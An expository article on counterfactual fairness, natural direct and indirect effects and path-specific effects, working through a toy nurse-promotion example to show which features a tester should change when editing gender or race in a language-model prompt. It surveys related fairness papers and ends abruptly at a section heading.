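# Counterfactual fairness and path-specific effects: which features should change when gender or race is edited in a prompt

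## Prompt edits and the causal ideas behind them

A counterfactual test is a common way to check a language model for bias. The tester takes a prompt that describes a person, changes one protected attribute, and checks whether the model's answer changes. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which a decision should not improperly depend. Researchers have run such tests on résumés, medical cases and accounts of personal conflicts. If the answer changes, they usually conclude that the attribute influenced it.

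The method borrows from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if some fact were different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* that a decision about a person is fair only if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. Later work on path-specific effects separates the routes by which an attribute influences a decision. Both ideas are about people, whose gender or race affected their schooling, work and friendships before anyone wrote a prompt about them. Editing a prompt changes only its words, so the tester has to decide which words to change.

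### One application, three edits

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to score applications for promotion. One applicant is Maria, a nurse with eight years' experience. Her application says that she took a three-year career break and captained her university's women's rugby team. A tester changes "Maria" to "Mark" and "she" to "he", then runs the model again. Should the tester also change the career break or the rugby team?

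The simplest approach is an attribute swap, which changes only the words that state or signal the attribute. Much current testing works this way. The gender edits in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) replace the pronouns after a candidate's name, turn "Neil" into "Neila", or put "male" in front of a job title, and leave the rest of the résumé unchanged. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes an instruction for a model to change only one concept in a question.

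Even this modest aim can be hard to meet. The same instruction has the model change "a gay man" to "a gay woman", which keeps the orientation label but describes someone attracted to women instead of men. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), a study of how models assign blame in personal conflicts, faced a similar problem. Swapping one partner's gender in a romantic story also changes whether the couple is same-sex or different-sex. The study found that the gender asymmetry in blame was too persistent across models for this to be the whole explanation. If Maria's application mentioned a husband, swapping her gender would likewise turn a different-sex couple into a same-sex one.

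As it stands, the swap produces a Mark who took three years off and captained a women's rugby team. The captaincy is odd, and a model might treat it as a mistake or as a sign that Mark is transgender. The new score could then reflect that oddity as well as Mark's gender.

A propagated edit changes the attribute and also the stated features that would have differed as a result. If women in Maria's position take long breaks to look after children and men mostly do not, Mark may never have taken one. The natural edit is then to add the three years to his experience, raising it from eight years to eleven. The rugby line is harder to edit because Mark would presumably have played for the men's team, if he played at all, and competed with different people for the captaincy.

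The tester can also change some features and keep others. Someone who wants to know whether the model treats a career break the same way for a man and a woman has to keep the break, but may still want to remove the absurd captaincy. The table gives one version of each edit.

| Line in the application | Maria | Attribute swap | Propagated edit | Partly propagated edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns | Maria, she | Mark, he | Mark, he | Mark, he |
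| Career break | three years | three years | none | three years |
| Experience | eight years | eight years | eleven years | eight years |
| Rugby | captain, women's team | captain, women's team | player, men's team | captain, men's team |

How much of the text is edited measurably affects the results. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés, keeping work history, education and skills identical. They changed the name, honorific and pronouns, and also a few descriptive phrases. For example, the female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager" where the male version described a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five language models then estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert.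 The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

In a second experiment, on 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the two kinds of wording separately. The male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter's role, but in only one in the expert's role. The male-coded phrases raised it in all eight combinations of model and role. A tester who changed only the name, honorific and pronouns would therefore have found a smaller gap, and only in half of the combinations.

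Whether the phrases belong in the edit depends on whether one sees them as a consequence of gender, like Maria's career break. Keita and colleagues included them because people often describe male and female candidates in these different terms. They kept the work history fixed, so the experiment is a partly propagated edit.

### The causal vocabulary

Causal inference represents decisions of this kind with a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first affects the second. For Maria, a tester might draw arrows from gender to career break, from career break to experience, and from both career break and experience to the score. A descendant of gender is any variable that gender affects, directly or through other variables, so the break, the experience and the score are all descendants. The break is also a mediator, because gender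 affects the score through it.

Some variables are correlated with gender without being descendants of it. Suppose the hospital hired hardly any male nurses until recently, so its male nurses are younger and less experienced on average than its female nurses. If the tester compared the average scores of real men and women in the hospital's files, part of any difference would come from age. Age is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even where neither affects the other. Being a man would not have changed Maria's year of birth, so all three edits should leave her age unchanged.

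In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) use a graph of this type for hiring. They generated a dataset of 60,800 artificial résumés from United States population statistics. In their graph, education, work experience, name and address are mediators, and the confounders are characteristics, such as age, that the protected attribute does not affect. They built the dataset because they think inserting demographic details by hand can disrupt the realistic relationships between attributes. Mark's captaincy of a women's team is a small example.

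A graph shows only which variables affect which. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which says how its value follows from its causes and from unobserved background factors. A toy model for Maria needs two equations besides the one for the score:

- *experience* = years since qualifying − length of career break
- *length of career break* = three years for a woman who has had a child, and zero for everyone else

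Whether a nurse has had a child is a background factor, since the application does not mention it.

An intervention replaces one of the equations in a causal model with a fixed value. Setting gender to "man" for every applicant is an intervention, while selecting the male applicants is an observation. The selected group is also younger on average.

A counterfactual is narrower because it concerns one person whom the tester already knows something about. Kusner and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, calculate it in three steps. The first, abduction, infers the background factors from the known facts. Maria took a three-year break, so in the toy model she must have had a child. She has eight years' experience, so she must have qualified eleven years ago. The second step, action, sets gender to "man". The third, prediction, runs the equations again with the same background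 factors. The result is Mark, who has a child, no career break and eleven years' experience.

Suppose instead that nurses take long breaks mainly to care for a dying parent, and that sons do this as often as daughters. Abduction then implies that Maria had a dying parent, so Mark has one too. He takes the same three years off and has the same eight years' experience. Maria's application is identical under both assumptions, so the tester can't determine from it which version of Mark is right.

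The same difficulty arises with attributes other than gender. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends, according to the survey, on whether one regards the text's meaning as a causal descendant of the place it comes from. If annotators settle such cases by intuition, it is hard to know what guarantees hold for a system that learns from their edits.

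### Causes in the world and causes in the model

Maria's case involves two causal systems that are easy to confuse. The first is the world, where gender affects a person's history, which is partly why the prompt mentions a career break. The second is the language model, where the words of a prompt affect a score, so any effect of the break on Maria's score depends on the model.

Nobody can observe the life Maria would have led as a man, but the tester can easily observe her score as Mark by submitting both applications to the same model. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that in such a test "the causal system is the predictor itself". The tester chooses every word of the input and can repeat the run as often as needed. Knowledge of the first system comes from surveys, labour statistics and argument, which all leave room for assumptions such as the one about why nurses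 take breaks.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two levels of counterfactual. A textual counterfactual is the text that would have existed if the attribute had been different, and a prediction counterfactual is the model's output for that text. An attribute swap goes straight to the model's output, using an edited text that may not be a textual counterfactual.

To get around the missing knowledge, Toker and colleagues used simulated job candidates in their own experiments. They wrote a structural causal model in which gender affects a candidate's quality only through mediators such as education and work experience. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a personal statement for each candidate. To obtain a counterfactual, they changed one attribute, recalculated its descendants, kept the background factors fixed and had GPT-4o write the statement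 again.

This design made it possible to measure both systems on the same scale, which adds up the changes in the probabilities of ratings such as "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding". In the invented world, changing the candidate's gender had an effect of 0.369 on the true rating, and changing age had an effect of 0.913. When GPT-4o rated the statements, the effects were 0.208 and 0.355. GPT-4o had no training on this invented world, so there was no reason for its ratings to match, and the lower figures are not errors. They show how much the two systems can differ even when every text comes from a known causal model.

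The researchers also tested what happens when an editor has to work without the equations. They gave a different model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, the original statements and asked it to edit them under four instructions:

- make the change, with no mention of anything else;
- make the change and keep every other concept fixed;
- make the change and keep the confounders fixed;
- make the change, keep the confounders fixed, and let the mediators, which the instruction names, vary.

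They then compared the effects of the edited texts with those of their own counterfactuals, averaging the error over several attributes and three rating models. The four instructions had errors of 0.59, 0.54, 0.55 and 0.57, in the order above, where zero would mean perfect agreement. Toker and colleagues describe the last instruction as the best performer, presumably because it is the soundest in causal terms, but keeping everything else fixed had the lowest average error, though the differences are small. One plausible explanation is that the last instruction specified which features could change but not how, so Gemini had to guess. A tester who decides that Mark's career break may change also has to guess how, unless someone supplies an equation for career breaks.

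Outside an invented world, people have to supply that equation. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Plečko (2026) writes out two structural causal models, one for the real world and one for the generative model. Both contain a protected attribute, confounders, mediators and an outcome, but the equations may differ. In ordinary machine learning, only the equation for the outcome differs, because real applicants' education and work history are already fixed. A language model can also produce those features itself, for example when someone asks it to write a story about a person of a given race and age, so it needs its own equations for the mediators. Plečko can estimate many of the quantities in both systems from data, but people must supply the graph's causal assumptions, and he lists this as a limitation of the method.

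The tester also has limited control over the second system. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt edit as an intervention on a variable such as a patient's gender, and points out that a tester can carry it out in many ways, such as changing the pronouns or stating the gender outright. The tester can choose the exact words but can't precisely control the shift in meaning they cause inside the model, because new words also alter the grammar and word statistics of the prompt. For example, a model may associate "Mark" and "Maria" with different ages, nationalities or social backgrounds, as well as different genders. The tester has to find out by experiment what else an edit changed.

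## Counterfactual fairness and how it differs from swapping a word

Kusner and colleagues defined counterfactual fairness for any system that makes predictions about people. They write A for the protected attribute, X for a person's other observed features, U for the unobserved background factors and Ŷ for the prediction. In the notation of *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the same four researchers, the prediction is counterfactually fair if

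P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if the attribute had been a′. In words, belonging to another group would not have changed this person's prediction.

Both sides of the equation condition on the same facts because both concern the same person. Comparing Maria with a real man who has eight years' experience would not show what she would have been like as a man, because in the toy model of nurses' careers he qualified eight years ago and she qualified eleven years ago.

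Kusner and colleagues also considered a weaker rule that only requires the average prediction to stay the same when everyone's attribute changes. They rejected it because a system could satisfy it while strongly favouring half the people and strongly penalising the rest.

### Computing the counterfactual

Abduction, action and prediction, the three steps that turned Maria into Mark, also show which predictors satisfy the definition. Kusner and colleagues' first example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

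Suppose X measures how strongly a driver prefers red, A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and U is the driver's aggressiveness. Let X = A + U, and let the accident rate equal U. Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 3.

1. Abduction: the driver's aggressiveness must be 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Action: set A to 0.
3. Prediction: recompute the preference for red, which falls to 0 + 2 = 2.

An insurer that sets its price by X alone would base this driver's price on a value of 3 in the actual world and 2 in the counterfactual one. That is unfair under the definition, even though the insurer never uses race. An insurer that uses X − A would base the price on 2 in both worlds. Its formula includes race only to subtract what race contributed to the driver's taste in cars.

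The result holds for any linear version of the example. If X = αA + βU and the accident rate is γU, a regression of accidents on both X and A gives the prediction (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which simplifies to γU. A regression on X alone leaves some of the effect of race in the price.

When a fact has more than one possible explanation, abduction assigns each a probability. Maria's break, for example, could have been for either a child or a dying parent. Mark then has some chance of a three-year break, so the definition compares two distributions of scores.

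### Predictors that use only non-descendants

Kusner and colleagues prove in their first lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute, which are variables the attribute does not affect. The proof follows from the three steps, because changing the attribute leaves a non-descendant such as Maria's year of birth the same in both worlds, and so any score computed from non-descendants alone is also the same. The background factors are non-descendants too, so a predictor may use them if it can infer them.

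The lemma allows some uses of a descendant. The insurer's X − A contains one, and passes because the effect of race cancels. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) showed that in almost all causal models where every variable is discrete, a function of a person's other features passes only if it ignores the attribute's descendants. If every feature in such a model is a descendant, a function passes only if it gives everyone the same score. Kusner and colleagues avoid this by inferring background factors from the features and the attribute together.

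They tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. They predicted each student's average grade in the first year from their entrance-exam score and earlier grades, with race and sex as protected attributes. They believed that race and sex affected all the grades and scores, so no observed feature was safe to use under the lemma. Instead, they built two fair predictors from background factors. For Fair K, they assumed that an unobserved quantity called knowledge influences the exam score, earlier grades and first-year average, and inferred it for each student. For Fair Add, they predicted each student's exam score and earlier grades from race and sex, and used only the differences between the actual and predicted values. They trained all the predictors on 80% of the students and measured the error on the rest.

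| Predictor | What it uses | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | exam score, grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | exam score, grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | what race and sex leave unexplained in exam score and grades | 0.918 |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Requiring fairness raised the error by about 5% or 6% over the Full predictor. The researchers then generated counterfactual students from the knowledge model and compared their predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both Full and Unaware, though Unaware came closer to counterfactual fairness. Changing sex made little difference, because in the fitted model sex had hardly any effect on the exam score or earlier grades.

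This test assumed that the knowledge model was true. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data can contradict parts of such a model but cannot confirm all of it, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Someone who doubts that a single quantity called knowledge influences all three results has no reason to accept that Fair K is fair.

### What a swap holds fixed

An attribute swap changes only the attribute A, while counterfactual fairness also recalculates every feature in X that depends on A. The two tests agree if no feature in X is a descendant of A. Otherwise, a predictor can pass either test and fail the other.

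A tester who relied on swapping race or sex would approve the unfair predictor, Unaware, and reject the fair one, Fair Add. Unaware never receives race or sex, so swapping them cannot change its output, yet it failed the counterfactual test for race. Fair Add compares a student's grades with the grades its model predicts for their race and sex. If the tester changes only the race, the predicted grades change but the actual grades don't, so Fair Add's output changes.

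The same thing can happen with Maria's application. The next table shows how Maria, the swapped Mark (eight years' experience and a three-year break), and the propagated Mark (eleven years' experience and no break) score under three rules.

| Scoring rule | Maria | Swapped Mark | Propagated Mark | Passes the swap? | Counterfactually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 8 | 8 | 11 | yes | no |
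| Experience plus length of any break | 11 | 11 | 11 | yes | yes |
| Experience, plus three years for a woman who took a break | 11 | 8 | 11 | no | yes |

The third rule would be favouritism towards women in a hospital where men also took breaks, but in the toy model no man ever takes one, so the swapped Mark could not exist there. The swap shows how the rule would treat a man who took a break, not how Maria would have fared as a man. That is still useful to know if such men exist or if the hospital wants a rule that would treat them properly.

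The dispute over the first rule is more familiar. Many people would say that experience is a fair basis for promotion, whatever caused the differences in it. Kusner and colleagues also sketched a version of their definition that allows decisions to depend on chosen descendants of the protected attribute.

The choice of edit also matters when engineers use the edited cases to correct a model. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) studied a model that makes predictions from tables, using records of children with suspected urinary infections and of criminal defendants. They made one set of counterfactuals by changing only race, and another by asking a small language model to change race and any feature it judged race to affect. From each set they computed a direction in the prediction model's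 internal activations, then pushed the activations along it to weaken the influence of race.

Anderson and colleagues tested each kind of correction in four settings. The correction learned from flips reduced the effect of race on predicted probability by 0.089 to 0.154 in three settings but increased it by 0.165 in the fourth. It lowered accuracy by 1 to 5.5 percentage points, though two of the four drops were not statistically significant. The correction learned from propagated records reduced the effect in all four settings, though by less (0.018 to 0.088), and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The researchers suggest that flips create unrealistic records, so the correction partly learns to respond to how unrealistic the records are. They also note that the two sets of records differed in size and filtering, so the experiment can't establish the cause.

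### How word substitution took the same name

Research on toxic comments applied the name "counterfactual fairness" to word swaps. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) examined a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They called a classifier f counterfactually fair if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every edited version x′, where ε is a permitted error. The formula includes no causal graph or background factors, so what it tests depends on how the tester produces x′. They replaced one identity term with another and called the resulting standard counterfactual token fairness.

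They described this as narrower than general counterfactual fairness and as a first step towards it. They also stressed that they were changing words in a text, not the real identities of individuals. For many comments, the narrowing makes little difference. "Some people are gay" is not about a particular person with an education and a career, so there are few other details that the edit should change. Even so, some sentences need more than one change. In their example, the counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple".

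Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured the average difference in score between a comment and versions of it with the identity terms swapped. On short non-toxic comments from another forum, the uncorrected classifier had a gap of 0.140. Adding swapped copies to the training data reduced the gap only to 0.127, while replacing every identity term with the same placeholder removed it. A training penalty for scoring swapped versions differently reduced the gap to 0.002 at its strongest setting. Overall performance on the toxicity task hardly changed.

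The improvement was mostly limited to the words used in training, so the classifier had mainly learned to treat those words alike. On twelve identity terms the researchers held back, the gap was 0.091 without correction, 0.090 with the placeholder and 0.076 with the strongest penalty.

Swapping a word should sometimes change a classifier's score. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They also expect asymmetry when a comment repeats a stereotype about one group or attacks a particularly vulnerable group. Requiring equal scores in these cases can harm the people the test is meant to protect.

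This problem appeared in the researchers' own results. Among test comments containing identity terms, the classifier with the strongest penalty got 83 wrong that the uncorrected one had got right. One of the researchers labelled these by hand and judged 27 to be asymmetric. The penalised classifier also got 20 right that the uncorrected one had got wrong, none of them asymmetric. The team also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected less asymmetry, but the classifier still came to treat the identity terms alike in toxic comments.

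Later work often drops the distinction between the two definitions. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) credits counterfactual fairness to Garg and colleagues. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) credits Kusner and colleagues, but adds that all non-protected attributes stay constant. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) starts from the 2017 definition but varies only the demographic information in a prompt.

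The original wording may have contributed to the confusion between counterfactual fairness and swapping a word. Kusner and colleagues explain their definition as changing A while "holding things which are not causally dependent on A constant". A reader who misses the words "which are not causally dependent on A" will think the definition means changing A and holding everything else constant, as a word swap does.

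In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave language models otherwise identical profiles under names that suggest different races and genders, and asked for decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. They state that this name substitution is not a counterfactual in Kusner and colleagues' sense, because it changes a signal of how others perceive a person, not the attribute itself. Kusner and colleagues had already suggested that randomising the names on job applications intervenes on one aspect of race, such as the employer's perception of it. On that reading, a name swap is a sound experiment about perception and needs no model of how race shapes a career.

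### The dispute over demographic parity

Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model that nobody can fully check. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that a simpler test, demographic parity, gives the same result. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so the hospital's scores for men and women, for example, must have the same average and spread. Anyone with the scores and the group labels can check this.

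In the first half of their argument, they assume that background factors are independent of the protected attribute. A counterfactually fair prediction then depends only on factors that have the same distribution in every group, so the predictions do too. In the second half, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, label its output a background factor, and define a new predictor that returns that factor. Changing the attribute doesn't change the factor, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

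They also reran the law-school experiment with a very simple alternative method, which converts each student's score to a position within their own group and then to the same position on a common scale. Its error was 0.919, compared with 0.936 for their version of Fair K. Their version of Fair Add had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions differed clearly between groups.

Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that neither standard implies the other. He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the special case where nothing confounds the attribute and the predictor uses only background factors. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for an unconfounded model of university admissions. The implication fails once a predictor uses a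 feature that is correlated with the attribute but not caused by it. Age is such a feature at the hospital, where the male nurses are younger on average. A score based on age alone is counterfactually fair by the lemma, yet men and women receive different average scores.

Silva objects mainly to the second half, because calling a predictor's output a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything in the world. He considers a predictor much like Rosenblatt and Witter's simple rival, which scores people by how far they stand above or below their own group's average. This predictor satisfies demographic parity, but to be counterfactually fair it would also need each person to keep the same standing in the counterfactual world. Suppose Maria is two standard deviations above the average for women. If the correlation between people's results as women and as men is 1, she would also be two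 above the average for men, but if it is 0.5, her expected standing as a man is only one above. We can't estimate that correlation from any data, because we never observe the same person's results in both worlds.

Fawkes and Evans give an even simpler case. Suppose a system accepts half of the men and half of the women. Those rates could arise if every applicant would have received the same decision as a member of the other sex. They could also arise if every accepted woman would have been rejected as a man, and every rejected woman accepted.

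Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result lets them build a causal model of their choice, and they cite earlier work showing that demographic parity is not enough once someone else has specified the model. Their construction works when they can choose the model, but it doesn't show that the chosen model is true, and a tester asking about Maria needs a model of nurses' actual careers. Silva's argument is stronger. When the attribute is unconfounded and the predictor uses only background factors, unequal score distributions show that something is wrong, but equal distributions don't prove that each person was treated fairly. Despite his reply, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the claim of equivalence.

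### Whether causes of the attribute must be protected too

A related dispute concerns variables that come causally before the protected attribute. A mother's race affects her child's race and is not a descendant of it, so under the lemma a predictor could use the mother's race, which would allow indirect discrimination by race. Kusner and colleagues responded that the fault would lie in the list of protected attributes, and that one should typically expect the list to include the causes of anything already on it, a property called ancestral closure.

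Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, read the passage as an explicit requirement, and Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, criticised it as a serious limitation. If the list is closed in this way and the background factors are independent of one another, then the men who applied to law school would, had they been women, have looked just like the women who did apply. That is plausible in a randomised trial, but Fawkes and colleagues point out that in the 1950s many of those men would never have attended college had they been born female.

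Silva answers that ancestral closure was never part of the definition. The paragraph came out of a discussion with peer reviewers, and he takes the blame for its confusing wording. Which attributes to protect is a value judgement that the definition takes as given, so a modeller may include the mother's race or leave it out.

That removes the supposed requirement, but the problem of who applies remains. Fawkes and colleagues describe a law-school applicant with a disability that halves the time she can study. She must be exceptional to have applied at all, yet a model fitted only to applicants would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that if the disability can only lower grades, a sensible counterfactually fair predictor will rank her at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same grades. This is true, but how much higher she should rank depends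 on what her grades would have been without the disability, and a model fitted only to applicants may underestimate them. Silva agrees that such selection is an extremely important problem for causal models.

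## Direct, mediated and path-specific effects

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of gender on a decision, including any that passes through a nurse's years of experience. Someone who wants to forbid some paths and allow others has to measure their effects separately. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined these effects in a way that works even when causes interact, for example when a career break hurts a woman's chances more than a man's.

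### Four scores for one applicant

Maria's application needs a slightly different toy model to show such an interaction. Let A be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let M be the length of the career break in years, and let U be a background factor that gender does not affect. Suppose that

- M = 0.5 + 1.5A + U
- score = 70 − 4M − 3A − A·M

The equation for M describes the world, where being a woman lengthens the break by a year and a half. In the score equation, the language model deducts 4 points from everyone for each year of break. It also deducts 3 points from women regardless of the break, and 1 more point for each year of a woman's break.

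Maria took three years off, so U = 3 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 1. As a man she would have taken 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 years. Her actual score is 70 − 12 − 3 − 3 = 52.

Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the score she would get if the application gave her gender as a, while her break had the length it would have had if her gender were a′. This is a nested counterfactual, because the counterfactual break M(a′) sits inside the counterfactual score. The two genders and the two breaks give four scores:

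| | Break she took as a woman, M(1) = 3 | Break she would have taken as a man, M(0) = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Application says woman | 52 | 59.5 |
| Application says man | 58 | 64 |

Each of Pearl's effects is a difference between two such scores:

- The **total effect** changes her gender and lets the break follow. It is Y(0, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) = 64 − 52 = 12.
- The **natural direct effect** changes her gender and keeps the break she actually took. It is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(1)) = 58 − 52 = 6.
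- The **natural indirect effect** keeps her gender and gives her the break she would have taken as a man. It is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) = 59.5 − 52 = 7.5.
- The **controlled direct effect** changes her gender with the break set to a length m that the tester picks. It is Y(0, m) − Y(1, m) = 3 + m, which is 3 points with no break and 8 points with a five-year break.

Pearl explains the difference between natural and controlled effects with a drug that helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, which the patient takes only while on the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, who would take no aspirin without it. It has a controlled direct effect if a doctor prescribes aspirin with or without the drug. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding variables fixed can block the paths through them but not the direct path.

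### What an attribute swap estimates

Changing "Maria" to "Mark" and leaving the three-year break in place produces the score Y(0, M(1)). When a prompt states the person's actual mediator values, an attribute swap estimates the natural direct effect for that person, which here is 6 points. The tester doesn't need the equation for M to get this score, because the application already contains the break Maria took as a woman, but does need it to get the scores of 59.5 and 64.

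Following the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, Pearl notes that measuring the natural direct effect in people would require testing each person both with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. A language model, however, can be tested both ways.

Pearl regards his definition as a literal translation of a legal test. In a 1996 employment case, a United States appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, make the same connection and extend it to experiments in which researchers send employers identical résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names.

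For one person, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at the mediator values she already has. The two can differ when averaged over many applications. A tester who swaps the gender in every woman's application and leaves her break unchanged measures the average natural direct effect for women. Setting every break to two years before swapping the gender gives the controlled direct effect at two years, which is 5 points in the toy model. A tester who invents a résumé and writes male and female versions also measures a controlled direct effect, because no real applicant's gender determined its contents.

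The measured effect also depends on the gender of the original applicant. Suppose the original application came from a real Mark with U = 1 and a break of 1.5 years. Changing his name to Maria would lower the score from 64 to 59.5, a difference of 4.5 points. Two testers could therefore run the same swap on the same model and report different effects, 6 points if they started with women's applications and 4.5 if they started with men's.

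Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which mediators are listed. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou warn in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization* (2020) that any effect passing through an omitted variable is counted as part of the direct effect. If Maria's application does not mention children and the language model infers from her name that she has some, the direct effect measured by the swap will include the influence of that inference.

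### Why the separate effects do not add up

Changing only the label adds 6 points to Maria's score and changing only the break adds 7.5, for a sum of 13.5, but changing both adds only 12. The totals differ because the model deducts an extra point per year for a woman's break. Shortening the break by a year and a half removes 1.5 points of that deduction, and relabelling Maria as a man removes all of it, so adding the two separate effects counts the same 1.5 points twice.

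A tester who makes the changes one after the other always arrives at 12, though the order decides how much each change contributes.

| Order | Contribution of the label | Contribution of the break | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, then break | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Break, then label | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 |

Pearl proves the general relation behind the table, that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Changing Mark back into a woman while keeping his 1.5-year break subtracts 4.5 points, so the total is 7.5 − (−4.5) = 12. In a linear model without interactions, a change and its reverse have effects of equal size, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Without the A·M term, the label would account for 3 points and the break for 6, for a total of 9 whichever changes first.

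Nabi and Shpitser avoid the problem by defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which gives 6 points for Maria. The two effects then always add up to the total, but the definition fixes the order in which they are calculated. The share of the effect that passes through the career break therefore depends on the convention chosen. For Maria, it is half (6 of 12 points) under their definition and 62.5% (7.5 of 12) under Pearl's.

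Effects along different paths can also have opposite signs. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of clots. A study of the total effect might find little harm even if the direct effect were serious. Similarly, a propagated edit could leave a score unchanged if the model penalised women directly but rewarded something more common in women's careers.

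### New values along some arrows and old values along others

Real applications have several mediators, and some affect others. Maria's break reduced her experience, so gender can affect the score through the break alone or through the break's effect on experience. A path-specific effect measures the influence along a chosen set of paths. Pearl's definition uses the attribute's new value along the chosen paths and its old value along all others. To compute the effect, we evaluate the equations in causal order, giving each equation the new version of a cause if the arrow from that cause lies on a chosen path, and the old version otherwise.

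Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, work this out for a linear model with two mediators. Leaving out the terms for characteristics such as age, which gender does not affect, the equations are

- M = m₀ + αA + ε₁
- L = l₀ + βA + γM + ε₂
- Y = y₀ + δA + μM + λL + ε₃

where the ε terms are background factors. In Maria's case M can be the career break, L her years of experience and Y her score. The coefficient β covers any effect of gender on experience that bypasses the break, such as part-time work.

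Suppose the hospital forbids the direct arrow from gender to score and every path that starts with the break, but permits the path through part-time work. In that case the score to compute is Y(0, M(0), L(1, M(0))). Gender is "man" in the equations for the score and the break, but stays "woman" in the equation for experience, which nevertheless receives the shorter break. The forbidden effect of being a woman is

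δ + α(μ + λγ).

Here δ is the direct part, αμ travels from the break straight to the score, and αγλ travels from the break through experience.

Suppose being a woman adds 1.5 years to the break and reduces experience by half a year through part-time work. Each year of break also reduces experience by a year. The score starts at 38, rises by 3 points per year of experience, and falls by 2 per year of break and by 4 if the applicant is a woman. With a three-year break and eight years' experience, Maria again scores 52. The forbidden effect is −4 + 1.5 × (−2 − 3) = −11.5 points.

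Chiappa and Gillam remove this effect by correcting the applicant's mediators:

1. Infer Maria's background factors from her actual break and experience.
2. Recompute the break without the effect of gender, which shortens it from 3 years to 1.5.
3. Recompute experience from the shorter break, but keep the half-year lost to part-time work. Experience rises from 8 years to 9.5.
4. Score the corrected application without the penalty for being a woman. The result is 38 − 3 + 28.5 = 63.5, which is 11.5 points higher than before.

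These are the steps of abduction, action and prediction, with the change of gender limited to certain arrows. A tester can use them to work out exactly what a partly propagated edit should contain. Here, the edited application would be Mark's and would show a 1.5-year break and 9.5 years' experience. In this model, an attribute swap would score 56, and a fully propagated edit, with ten years' experience, would score 65.

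The correction depends on how accurate the equations are. If gender affects the length of breaks in a way the linear equation misses, the missed effect ends up in the estimated background factor. That factor then differs between men and women, and the correction carries the difference into the supposedly fair score. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replace the linear equations with neural networks and add a training penalty that discourages the inferred factors from depending on the protected attribute.

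### Constraining the effect instead

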